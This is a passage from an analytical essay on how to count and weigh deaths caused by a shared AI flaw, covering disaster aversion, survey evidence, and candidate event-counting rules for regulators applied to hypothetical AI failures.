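But shared technology tends to increase the correlation. Bernard and colleagues mention car navigation software, which could even out differences in driving skill, though a bug might make it fail in every car on the same date, so that drivers' accident risks rise together. The medication assistant could have a similar effect, since it gives patients of careless and careful clinics the same advice and makes them all depend on one model. A regulator who welcomes the equal advice but fears the shared dependence can't treat them as separate issues.

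Experiments have produced conflicting results about which concern people put first. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, compared the certain loss of one unidentified life with equal, independent risks for everyone in the group. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 people asked would sacrifice one person to keep 99 others safe rather than give each of the 100 a 1 in 100 risk. When Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people chose the risk for everyone.

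Keller and Sarin also asked how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10 percent risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5 percent risk and the 50 southerners with a 15 percent risk. All but one of the 53 people chose equal doses. But this hardly tests disaster aversion, because the death toll varies about as much under either option (the standard deviation is 3.0 with equal doses and 2.96 without).

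### The case for shared fates

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues that it can be better for people to share a risk than to face opposite outcomes. If a coin picks whether Ann or Bob dies, an impartial evaluator already knows that one will live and one will die, and which one it is shouldn't matter. Ann and Bob might each accept that gamble, but only because they don't know who will lose. If they share a coin that decides whether both live or both die, the evaluator doesn't know the outcome, and their interests never diverge. Because they are like one person taking a risk, Fleurbaey thinks the evaluator should respect their own view of it.

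He values each outcome at its equally distributed equivalent, the level of well-being that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Suppose life is worth 4 and death 0, and the evaluator finds this equivalent by averaging the square roots of people's well-being and squaring the result. If both people live, the value is 4. If one lives, it is ((2 + 0)/2)², or 1. The shared coin therefore averages 2, separate coins 1.5 and the coin that picks a victim 1, the reverse of the disaster-averse ranking.

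Fleurbaey acknowledges that, awkwardly, this method can make the verdict on one person's risk depend on someone the risk doesn't affect. Suppose Ann takes a gamble between 4 and 0, while Bob has 2 whatever happens. She values the gamble as much as a certain 2, and it doesn't affect Bob, who might even have died long ago. Yet the evaluator scores the gamble at about 1.7 because it makes Ann unequal to Bob, and would score the two of them at 2 if she refused it.

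The shared-fate argument also has little force when a flaw kills only a small share of the people exposed to it. The faulty update kills 1,000 of a million patients, so the outcome is still very unequal. The two versions of the assistant each kill ten people a year on average, and the square-root method favours the version with the shared flaw by the equivalent of one death every 2,000 years. The argument would matter if a flaw killed either everyone exposed to it or no one.

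Some ideas about shared fates concern company rather than equality. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, point out that people may find death easier to face together, which could be a reason to send soldiers on patrol in groups. They would therefore also consider how many others each person dies with. But a common cause gives the update's victims no company, because they die in different towns, probably without knowing that anyone else is dying for the same reason.

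How the risk is distributed may also matter. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, imagines three people who eat an unregulated food that will kill one of them on average. In the first case, there is a one in three chance that all three die together. In the second, exactly one dies, and it could be any of them. In the third, one identified person is sure to die. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes will find the first case the worst, while someone who wants equal chances will find the third the worst. Bovens thinks avoiding a catastrophe may matter most if the worst outcome is death, but avoiding inequality may matter most if it is a ruinous medical bill.

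The faulty update can belong to the first or the third of these cases, depending on what people know. Before release, nobody knows which warning will disappear, so the risk is spread over many patients. Afterwards, it falls only on those who take the two drugs. If there are 10,000 of them, each has a 1 in 10 chance of dying that year. If a bad update always affected the same drugs, it would add 1 in 10,000 to these patients' yearly risk, and that alone would reach HSE's limit for individual risk. The flaw would then be unacceptable for a reason unrelated to disaster aversion, even though the average patient's risk is only 1 in 100,000.

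### What people say they prefer

Regulators have long assumed that the public minds large accidents more than small ones. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that people seemed to accept a much greater social impact from many small accidents than from rare severe ones, according to Rheinberger and Treich.

But most surveys have not found that people consider deaths worse when they happen in a single disaster. Of the 19 studies in Rheinberger and Treich's table on risks to life, 13 found that people accepted the more catastrophic option, three found that people were averse to disasters, and three had mixed results. One survey asked 222 people to compare 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident with the same number in separate accidents. Twenty percent thought the single accident was worse, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were. Only 23 percent would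 have spent a safety budget on preventing large accidents instead of small ones.

Small changes in wording can reverse people's answers. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 people. One would save exactly 200, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain result, but 78 percent chose the gamble when the same options were described in terms of deaths.

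The type of hazard matters too. One survey found disaster aversion about nuclear accidents. Another, about road accidents, implied an exponent of 0.84, meaning each extra death in an accident counts for a little less than the one before. At that exponent, the faulty update's 1,000 deaths would score 331 if counted as one event and 1,000 if counted separately. But the road study dealt with only a handful of deaths a year, far too few to support a conclusion about a thousand.

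The survey questions are hypothetical, and people rarely have to choose safety policy for a whole society. The questions also aren't quite about a shared flaw. Rheinberger and Treich define a catastrophe by how deaths cluster, whether by cause, time, place or group of people. By that definition, the faulty update is as catastrophic as an explosion that kills 1,000. But respondents who read about a train crash probably picture people dying in one place.

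In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff object to weighting accidents by size, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. The Lion Air crash, for example, mattered beyond the deaths it caused because FAA engineers expected the same design to cause 15 more crashes. If Slovic and his co-authors are right, we should ask what follows from a death, and the answer may differ depending on whether the cause was a shared flaw or a misread label.

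### The reasons for disaster aversion in a thousand towns

People who defend disaster aversion usually have in mind effects beyond the immediate deaths. A disaster can overwhelm emergency services, so people who could have been saved die. It can destroy a community or the institutions people need to recover. It can remove the equipment or organisations that would normally take over. It can also cause fear and reveal a danger nobody had recognised.

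Emergency services would cope with the faulty update because it kills 2.7 people a day across the country, with one death in each town over the year. Even if there were 20 hospital admissions for every death, each town would have a new patient only about every 18 days. If all 20,000 patients came to one town's hospital in a week, many would die for lack of treatment.

Communities would survive as well. A town of 20,000 that loses 1,000 people has lost one resident in 20, and perhaps its only doctor or most of a school class, while a town that loses one person has one bereaved family. The effect of size is clearest in extreme cases. Rheinberger and Treich report an argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that losing 200 million Americans would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200, because it would destroy most of the country. Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophe avoidance appeals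 to people only when they fear for the existence of later generations. The harm from the faulty update is far too small to threaten a country or later generations.

Members of a community can live far apart. If the two drugs treat a rare disease and the update kills a third of the people who have it, their patients' association might collapse even though the victims lived in different towns. The common source would matter here because it concentrated the deaths in one group, which unrelated errors would be unlikely to do.

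The update can cause more grief if its victims are scattered across many families. If the 1,000 victims come from 1,000 families of four, 3,000 close relatives survive them. If the update kills 250 entire families instead, no one in those households is left to mourn. But 1,000 unrelated errors with victims scattered in the same way would bereave just as many people, so the extra grief comes from the scattering and not from the shared cause.

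Losing a fallback is different, because a shared flaw can remove every substitute at once. When the company discovers the missing warning, it may have to switch off the assistant for a million patients on the same afternoon. If one in 100 phones a pharmacist, pharmacists will get 10,000 calls. Patients may turn to another company's product, but it may use the same model and lack the same warning. Ordinary errors shut down one clinic's assistant at a time and leave the others working.

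The shutdown harms different people from those the flaw harmed, and their number depends on how many patients lose the service. That number would be the same if the company had found the flaw after three deaths. A weight based on the death toll would therefore underrate a flaw that kills few people but forces a million to do without the assistant.

A death from a shared flaw is also a much stronger sign of more deaths to come. Correcting a misread label after a death ends that danger, but after the first death from the update, the country can expect 2.7 more every day until someone restores the warning. Recognising the connection early is therefore very valuable, but the expected toll already includes those future deaths, so they shouldn't be counted again as a reason to give the toll more weight.

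Even after the company restores the warning, the bad update is evidence about how well the company tests. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the company is careful and ships such an update once every 1,000 years, and a 10 percent chance that it is careless and ships one every 20 years. The regulator should then expect bad updates to cause about six deaths a year on average. If the company ships one in its first year, Bayes' theorem raises the chance that it is careless to about 85 percent and the expected deaths to about 43 a year. The regulator would learn nearly as much from an update that killed three people before someone caught it, because it got past the same tests.

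Public alarm depends on whether anyone sees that the deaths share a cause. While each death looks like a local accident, nobody is alarmed, which is partly why the deaths continue. Once newspapers report that one update caused 1,000 deaths, fear could spread well beyond the people at risk. According to Rheinberger and Treich, people who lived near a nuclear plant in China rated the risk of an accident much higher after Fukushima.

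Alarm can save lives if it makes people check their prescriptions, but it can also lead to deaths if people abandon a useful product. Suppose the assistant's other warnings prevent 50 deaths a year. If half its users give it up for a year, 25 more people die. Those deaths should count as part of the harm. But fear is a poor measure of how bad a flaw is, because by that measure a flaw no one discovered would be less serious than one that someone found and fixed.

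### The case for adding up deaths

A patient who dies because of the update loses as much as a patient who dies because of a misread label. Suppose both can still be saved, but their doctor has only one dose of antidote. If we weight an event by raising its number of deaths to the power of 1.2, preventing the update's thousandth death is worth about 4.8 times as much as preventing a single unrelated death. This implies that the doctor should treat the victim of the update, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept. A defender of the weight could reply that it is meant for regulators, not doctors, but would then need a reason for it that doesn't rest on the value of the victims' lives.

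Disaster aversion can also lead a regulator to choose a policy that is worse for every patient. The shared-flaw version of the assistant kills ten people a year on average and scores about 13 at an exponent of 1.2. If the alternative were a set of unconnected products whose errors killed 12 people a year, all separately, it would score 12 and the regulator would choose it. Every patient's risk of death would then be 12 in a million instead of ten, because the regulator wanted to avoid many deaths from a single cause.

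Economists' standard methods avoid this result because they ignore clustering. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum, which is about $8 million at the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to Rheinberger and Treich. They also show that several common measures of social welfare do not distinguish the shared coin from the coin that picks a victim. The methods that do distinguish them have the same problem as in Ann's gamble, where the verdict on one person's risk can depend on people whom the risk does not affect.

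An analyst who sums harms linearly can still estimate the indirect harms and add them to the total. If 25 people die because users abandon the assistant and another ten because they could not reach a pharmacist, the update's toll is 1,035. The exponent of 1.2 gives 3,981 for the same update, which would be right only if the indirect harms were as bad as another 2,981 deaths. Someone who believes they are that bad should be able to say where the harm occurs.

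Some indirect harms are hard to estimate, such as the damage if patients stop trusting medical software for a decade, but even a rough allowance for each specific harm is better than a size weight. A size weight might roughly account for such harms overall, but it would be the same for 1,000 deaths in one town, where the hospital is overwhelmed, as for one death in each of 1,000 towns, where no hospital is. Insurers' fear of insolvency should also have its own allowance, because it depends on the size of claims and not on the number of deaths.

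The remaining view is that a death is worse in itself when others die from the same cause. To test this, suppose Ann and Bob live on different continents, have no relatives, and would die without anyone noticing. It is hard to see why one shared coin would be worse than two separate coins. Rheinberger and Treich reach no conclusion on whether society should be disaster averse, but the usual reasons for it all refer to consequences that this example removes.

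### Small harms that add up to a collapse

Many small harms could in principle do irreversible damage without any single disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could destroy humanity or permanently limit its future. In the usual account, an extremely capable system causes a sudden catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh argues that this account leaves out a second route, in which smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, accumulate until they pass a critical threshold.

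If there is such a threshold, the thousandth incident can do much more harm than the first, even if the two look identical. Suppose public trust in medical advice stands at 100 points, each scandal lowers it by two points, and it recovers by one point a month. If scandals come every three months, trust fully recovers between them. If they come every month, trust falls by a net one point a month and halves in about four years. If patients stop following doctors' advice at that level, the last scandal appears to cause the collapse, although the earlier ones made it possible.

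This is an argument against judging each harm in isolation, but it doesn't support counting harms by cause. The scandals could come from 50 different flaws in 50 products and still wear down the same trust. Their combined effect depends on whether they damage the same thing faster than it recovers. A shared flaw could speed up the damage by causing many harms at once, or slow it down if the public sees them all as one mistake that the company has since corrected.

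Linear summation can include this danger too, by adding each incident's contribution to the chance of collapse. However, nobody knows where the thresholds are, or whether they exist for a given kind of harm. Kasirzadeh's argument is a good reason to look for damage that builds up across incidents, but it does not justify giving the faulty update a higher weight, because the update's thousand deaths might add almost nothing to the chance of collapse.

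### One company that could have prevented every death

The company could also have prevented all the deaths from the update with a single decision, whereas preventing 1,000 unrelated errors would have required correcting each one separately.

A shared flaw makes the company's failure worse if the flaw was cheap to prevent. Suppose a missing warning killed 1,000 people, and a $1 million test would have revealed it. Skipping the test saved the company $1,000 for each person who died. If 1,000 unrelated errors had each killed one person, and each had cost $1 million to prevent, the company would have had to spend $1 billion to save the same number of people. Most people would blame the company more for skipping the test than for failing to prevent the unrelated errors. Linear summation, which counts every death equally, also gives the test priority because it saves far more lives per dollar.

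The deaths themselves don't become worse, because the harm depends on what happened to the patients. Suppose a contaminant that no test could have detected enters a drug and kills 1,000 people across the country. Their deaths share a cause and nobody is to blame, but they are as bad as the deaths from the update. Or suppose the company skips its test and an alert pharmacist catches the flaw after three deaths. Then 997 fewer people die, but the company is just as much to blame for its carelessness, because blame depends on what it knew and could have done.

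A common source makes it easier to hold someone responsible. In one of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich review, respondents blamed the authorities for repeated small accidents but regarded rare large ones as chance. The update is a rare mistake that causes many small accidents, so it has features of both. People may blame a thousand clinics or nobody while the deaths look unrelated, but once investigators find the flaw, they can name the company that released it.

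Even when victims can identify the company responsible, it may be unable to pay them. Rheinberger and Treich point out that a firm has less incentive to prevent an accident if the compensation would be more than it could afford. Suppose the assistant's maker has assets of $20 million and no insurance. At $50,000 per death, it can afford the roughly $500,000 a year that ordinary errors cost it. But the update's victims have claims of $50 million, and the company can pay only 40 percent of them before it goes bankrupt. Its owners would therefore spend too little on preventing shared flaws, even if they cared only about money and calculated perfectly. Governments can restore some of that incentive by requiring such firms to buy insurance, without anyone having to decide that deaths from a shared flaw are worse.

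## Which counting rule works for AI?

Insurers, banks and safety regulators wrote their counting rules for other hazards, and few of them considered one product that runs in a million places. The possible rules are easier to compare if we state each one precisely and apply them all to the same cases.

### Five candidate rules

1. The proximity rule treats occurrences as one event if they happen in the same town and the same calendar week.
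2. The root-cause rule joins occurrences that have the same apparent root cause and happen within twelve months of the first one.
3. The correction rule joins occurrences if, just before the first of them, one party could have prevented them all with one specific correction to a system it controlled. The party must have had the means to make the correction but need not have known about the problem. Withdrawing the product, or improving it in general, doesn't qualify as a specific correction.
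4. The period rule treats all harm from one system in a calendar year as one event, whatever the causes.
5. The two-account method doesn't produce a single number of events. One account lists every occurrence once, and the other gives the total harm from each shared cause. An occurrence with two shared causes appears under both, so nobody should add the cause totals together.

The proximity rule simplifies insurers' hours clauses and the unities of time and place. The root-cause rule follows DORA's test for banks and the clustering step that Gomez and colleagues use, though DORA's period is six months. The other three were devised for comparison, but each resembles something used in practice. For example, the period rule resembles the yearly cap in many insurance policies, and the account of shared causes resembles the FAA's total for one defect across a fleet.

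The correction rule counts harm by adapting a test from computer security. The CVE Program runs an international catalogue of publicly known software vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) say that the organisations that assign catalogue numbers should give separate numbers to vulnerabilities that are "Independently Fixable". If one error causes trouble only when another occurs, the pair gets a single number. The CVE test counts flaws, so a vulnerability gets one number whether it has harmed nobody or a million people.

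### The rules applied to four cases

In the first case, the company releases the faulty update to the medication assistant on 1 January, and the update kills 1,000 people in 1,000 towns over the year.

In the second, an attacker uses one weakness in an AI coding tool to steal data from 400 firms in 400 cities over a weekend. The tool's maker has not yet issued a patch.

In the third, one model makes 3,000 unrelated errors in a year, and each harms one person. The errors are spread at random across 1,000 towns.

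In the fourth, three companies train their models on the same web pages, one of which wrongly describes a dangerous dose as safe. All three models repeat the claim. Over a year, 600 people die in 600 towns. Of these people, 300 used the first company's model, 200 the second's and 100 the third's.

| Rule | Faulty update | Weekend attack | Unrelated errors | Shared false belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
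| Proximity | 1,000 events | 400 events | About 2,900 events | 600 events |
| Root cause | 1 event | 1 event | 3,000 events | 1 event |
| Correction | 1 event | 1 event | 3,000 events | 3 events |
| Period | 1 event | 1 event | 1 event | 3 events |
| Two accounts | 1,000 occurrences; one cause with 1,000 deaths | 400 occurrences; one cause with 400 firms | 3,000 occurrences; no shared cause | 600 occurrences; one cause with 600 deaths, in three parts |

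The proximity rule gives a different count from most of the other rules whenever harm is scattered. It suits a hospital that needs to know how many patients will arrive at once, but it misses every shared flaw in the table. It also groups unrelated errors. If 3,000 errors are spread over 1,000 towns and 52 weeks, some will fall in the same town and week by chance, which reduces the count by about 85.

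The period rule is the only one that counts the unrelated errors as one event. It can also split the deaths from a single flaw into two events. If the company had released the update on 1 July, the rule would have given two events, each with about 510 deaths, including ten from ordinary errors.

The root-cause and correction rules give the same count for the attack as described, but they would differ if the maker had issued a patch a month earlier and none of the 400 firms had installed it. The root-cause rule would still count one event, because the weakness would still be the common root cause. The correction rule would count 400, because just before the weekend the maker had nothing left to correct and each firm would have had to install the patch itself. That count is useful for studying why firms are slow to install patches, but it is a poor guide to how much damage one weakness can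 do.

The attack also has two possible root causes, the weakness and the attacker. If five attackers had used the same weakness, an investigator could find one root cause or five, but there would still be one event under the correction rule. If one attacker had used five weaknesses, an investigator who blamed the attacker would find one root cause, but there would be five events under the correction rule. Police and intelligence agencies usually want to group attacks by attacker. Gomez and colleagues mention MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that analysts use to link minor observations into a single campaign.

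The rules give different counts for the false belief because its source lies outside all three companies. The web page is the root cause of all 600 deaths. But by the time the first person died, correcting the page would have changed nothing, because the models had already learned the claim and each company had to fix its own model. The CVE Program has a similar rule for products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's specification. Each vulnerable product gets its own CVE number if there was a secure way to use the specification, and otherwise they all share one. By analogy, if the three companies could have screened out the false claim, they made three separate mistakes.

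Splitting this harm by company can hide it. If twenty companies' models had learned the claim and each company's models had caused 30 deaths, the total would still be 600, but no event would reach HSE's threshold of 50 under the correction and period rules.

### Tracing causes back too far

One objection to any rule based on causes is that every cause has its own causes. The update's victims died because the assistant omitted a warning. It omitted the warning because of a mistake in the training data, which remained because nobody checked the data, perhaps because the company had cut its testing budget. If the budget is the root cause, the 1,000 deaths should be counted together with every other death that better testing might have prevented. If we trace the causes back to the invention of language models, all the AI errors in the table have the same cause.

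The best reply is to stop at the last point where one party could have made a specific correction. Restoring the warning would have prevented the deaths, and investigators can check this by replaying the victims' questions. A larger budget isn't a specific correction, because the company might have spent the money on something else, and nobody can work out which deaths it would have prevented.

The correction rule would narrow the range of defensible counts for AI harm, but sometimes more than one would remain. In the earlier example, a mistake in the data removed three warnings. The company could have restored each one separately, or restored all three by correcting the data and retraining the model. Under the rule, this is one event, because one correction would have been enough. A company that preferred three events could argue that retraining a model is a general improvement. The CVE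 Program leaves the interpretation of "Independently Fixable" to the organisations that assign numbers and tells them to consult others in unusual cases.

Some deaths have two causes. If a clinic misread a label and the assistant then failed to warn the patient, either the clinic or the company could have prevented the death. If each death must go in exactly one event, an assessor has to choose between the causes. Keeping separate accounts of causes and occurrences lets the assessor list the death under both causes and still count it once among the occurrences.

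### Counting before the cause is known

A company may have to report within days, before anyone has established the cause. It can still apply the proximity and period rules, because they require only a date, a place and a product name. The root-cause and correction rules require a provisional answer, so someone has to decide in advance what to assume when the evidence is unclear.

Under the CVE Program's defaults, an organisation that can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable should give them one number, but if it can't tell whether two products share the vulnerable code, it should give them different numbers. It can merge or split the entries later, but it must withdraw any number that becomes redundant and explain why.

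For urgent reports, the better default is to count deaths that may share a cause as one disaster. Suppose a false alarm costs $200,000 in wasted investigation, while a correct alarm gets the faulty update fixed a week sooner and saves about 19 lives. At $5 million per death averted, that week is worth about $96 million, so the alarm is worthwhile if the chance that the deaths share a cause is more than about 1 in 500. An assessor deciding months later whether the product was tolerable has no such reason to assume a shared cause, and should give the range of possible totals instead.

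Provisional counts also need a fair reporting deadline. If a company discovers in June that deaths in January and March had the same cause, the deadline should be counted from June. Counting from March would put the company in breach as soon as it made the discovery, which would give companies a reason not to look for connections.

### Splitting and merging to suit a threshold

A developer that benefits from a low count will look for ways to divide the harm. Suppose the company sells the same faulty model under 25 version names, each used on 40,000 patients, and each version kills 40 people. If a rule defines events by version name, no event reaches 50 deaths. The same tactic works under the period rule if each version counts as a separate system.

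A company benefits from merging separate errors into one incident when a law counts incidents instead of deaths. If the company pays a fine for each incident, or a public register ranks companies by their number of incidents, the company could report 3,000 unrelated errors as one "reliability issue."

Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may exploit the definitions and thresholds in schemes that classify AI systems by risk. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds can also reward artificially low estimates of risk. Older industries have the same problem. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* describes "salami slicing", in which an assessor divides the hours of dangerous work among several people so that each person's risk looks small.

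The strongest defence is to let a regulator, rather than the developer, group the deaths. Companies would report each death separately, with the version and the underlying model, so the regulator could group the deaths and regroup them if a definition turned out to be wrong. The 25 version names would then make no difference, because all 1,000 reports would list the same model. To stay under the threshold, the company would have to hide deaths or falsify the model's name, and both are riskier than choosing a convenient definition.

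The CVE Program has another safeguard that an AI regulator could copy. The supplier of a product usually gets the first chance to number a vulnerability in it. But if the vulnerability is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether the vulnerability exists and, if so, arrange for someone else to number it. A supplier's denial therefore isn't final, although other organisations should accept its finding that a vulnerability exists.

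A staged release also divides the harm into smaller parts, and it is good practice because it reduces the number of deaths. The 25 version names leave the total at 1,000 deaths.

### Three reports of one death

The maker of the assistant, the clinic that uses it and a health regulator may each record the same death. An analyst who adds up their reports could count the update's 1,000 deaths as 3,000.

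This already happens with automated vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* warns that one crash may have several reports. NHTSA also cautions that the totals in some of its charts may exceed the number of crashes, partly because different companies report the same crash with different details. When one company files several versions of a report, NHTSA uses the latest.

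The remedy is to give each death one identifier and attach all the reports to it. Deaths from medication errors are rare enough that the date, town and product will usually be enough to match the reports when privacy rules prevent the use of names.

The overlap between reports can help estimate how many deaths nobody has reported. Suppose the company lists 400 deaths from the update, hospitals list 300, and 120 are on both lists. The lists add up to 700 deaths, or 580 without duplicates. The company's list includes 120 of the hospitals' 300 deaths, or 40 percent. If it also includes 40 percent of all the deaths, the true total is 400 / 0.4, or 1,000. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the lists are independent, and its estimate is too low if well-publicised deaths are more likely to appear on both.

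Someone also has to be responsible for the total. In the CVE system, a supplier that finds a vulnerability in another supplier's component must let that supplier number it first, if that supplier is authorised to assign numbers. In an equivalent system for AI, clinics would report deaths, and the model's maker or a regulator would keep the total for each shared cause. Ziosi and colleagues point out two difficulties. The same company can be both a developer and a provider of services, and there is no standard way to list the components an AI product depends on. They mention proposals for an "AI bill of materials", which would list these components. Without one, a clinic may not know whose model it is using.

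The clinic and the company can each include the same death in their own safety records. The death is double-counted only when someone adds the records together.

### Different purposes need different counts

Individual risk doesn't depend on how failures are grouped, so it should be measured by counting occurrences. That also requires the number of people exposed, which is often missing. NHTSA notes that its summary crash data are not normalised for how many vehicles each company has on the road or how far they drive, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars.

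Whether a model is safe enough to release depends on how much harm one flaw could do, so a regulator needs a forecast of the total harm from each plausible shared cause. According to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*, HSE is more precautionary where the potential consequences are high, and gives more weight to sound engineering practice. The document describes high-hazard situations as those that could harm large numbers of people in a single event. The medication assistant fits that description under the root-cause rule but not under the proximity rule.

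A limit on the rate of failure can't replace this forecast, because it doesn't show whether the failures would come separately or all at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures that prevent continued safe flight should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would reach that limit with one such failure every 67 years. A million AI deployments that each run for 1,000 hours a year would reach it with one failure a year.

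A regulator should also track the total risk from a shared cause across successive releases. Ziosi and colleagues say developers often compare a new model's risk only with that of an earlier model or a competitor's, so the absolute level can rise unnoticed. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 10 percent, the last carries about 2.6 times the original risk, though no single increase looks alarming. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base a release decision on a threshold alone, and recommend using thresholds to inform the decision.

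Speed matters more than accuracy in urgent reporting, so the period rule works best, with a monthly limit instead of a yearly total. The root-cause rule can add to it by grouping cases that look related, even if a shared cause is unconfirmed. A company should report when either count passes its limit.

The correction rule is the most useful for learning from failures because it shows engineers what to fix. In the false-belief case, it identifies three tasks, one for each company, while the root-cause rule identifies only a web page that is no longer the problem. Engineers should also count flaws that have not hurt anyone yet, as the CVE Program does. Its rules allow a new number for the weakness that remains after an incomplete fix. If the company restored the missing warning in English but not in Spanish, the flaw in the Spanish version could get its own number.

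The main argument for keeping both accounts is that an assessor can derive all these counts from them. But a law that applies to events with more than 50 deaths still has to specify which account to use and define a shared cause. For a limit meant to prevent disasters, the most defensible choice is the total for each shared cause, using the correction test to decide how far back to trace causes. When several companies' models have learned the same error, the regulator should also add up the deaths across companies, because the twenty companies with 30 deaths each would otherwise go unnoticed.

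### The faulty update in two accounts

Suppose an assessor examines the medication assistant at the end of the year in which the company shipped the faulty update. After she removes duplicate reports, her account of occurrences contains 1,010 deaths. At first she has no reason to connect them, so her account of shared causes is empty.

Ordinary errors rarely kill fewer than 4 or more than 16 people a year, so in a year with 1,010 deaths, something else probably killed between 994 and 1,006. This calculation doesn't identify what caused those extra deaths.

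The assessor then looks for the cause. The company has kept the conversations of 800 of the people who died, and she puts their questions to the old and new versions of the model. In 792 cases, only the new version omits the warning. In the other eight, both versions give the same bad advice, so she leaves those deaths out of the update's total.

The remaining 210 deaths have no saved conversation. Medical records show that 160 of these people took both drugs, and there are no records for the other 50. She could borrow the confidence scores from the NRC's manual, Wierman, Rasmuson and Mosleh's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007). Scoring the 792 tested cases at 1.0, the 160 at 0.5 and the 50 at 0.1 would give a total of 877.

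That is probably too low. The update caused 99 percent of the deaths she could test, so it probably caused most of the others too. If the missing conversations are typical, it caused about 208 of the other 210 deaths, which brings the total to 1,000 and agrees with the estimate from the excess. If the conversations are missing for a reason connected with the harm, for example because phones delete them and clinics don't, the true figure could be different.

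| Entry | What the assessor records |
| --- | --- |
| Occurrences | 1,010 deaths, with one identifier each |
| Exposure | One million deployments for one year |
| Shared cause | Mistake in the training data that removed the warning about two drugs |
| Correction | Restore the warning; the company could have done this for every deployment |
| Time window | From the installation of the update to the installation of the corrected version; still open on 3,000 phones |
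| Evidence for the cause | Replays of 800 conversations, of which 792 fail only on the new version |
| Deaths from the cause | Best estimate 1,000; at least 792; at most 1,002 |
| Other deaths | About ten, with no shared cause found so far |
| Flawed deployments without a death | About 999,000 |

The window stays open because 3,000 phones still lack the corrected version. Those phones would cause about three more deaths in the following year, and these deaths would belong to the same cause even though they happened after the company announced a fix.

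The uncertainty about the total doesn't matter for most decisions. Even the minimum of 792 deaths is far above a threshold of 50. The uncertainty matters more to someone who gives large events extra weight, because with an exponent of 1.2 the score could range from about 3,000 to 3,990. If a law set its threshold at 1,000 deaths, the assessor could not say whether the update had passed it.

The record also can't show how often the company will ship such an update, and HSE's criterion for societal risk requires that frequency. Before the release, the company estimated once in 1,000 years. Perrier would adjust such an estimate as data arrive, by an amount that depends on how much evidence supported it. If that evidence was equivalent to 1,000 years of records with one bad update, adding a year with one bad update makes the new estimate two in 1,001 years, or about once in 500 years. If it was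 equivalent to only 100 years of records with a tenth of a bad update, the new estimate is 1.1 in 101 years, or about once in 92 years. The assessor should therefore ask the company what its estimate was based on and record the answer next to the number.
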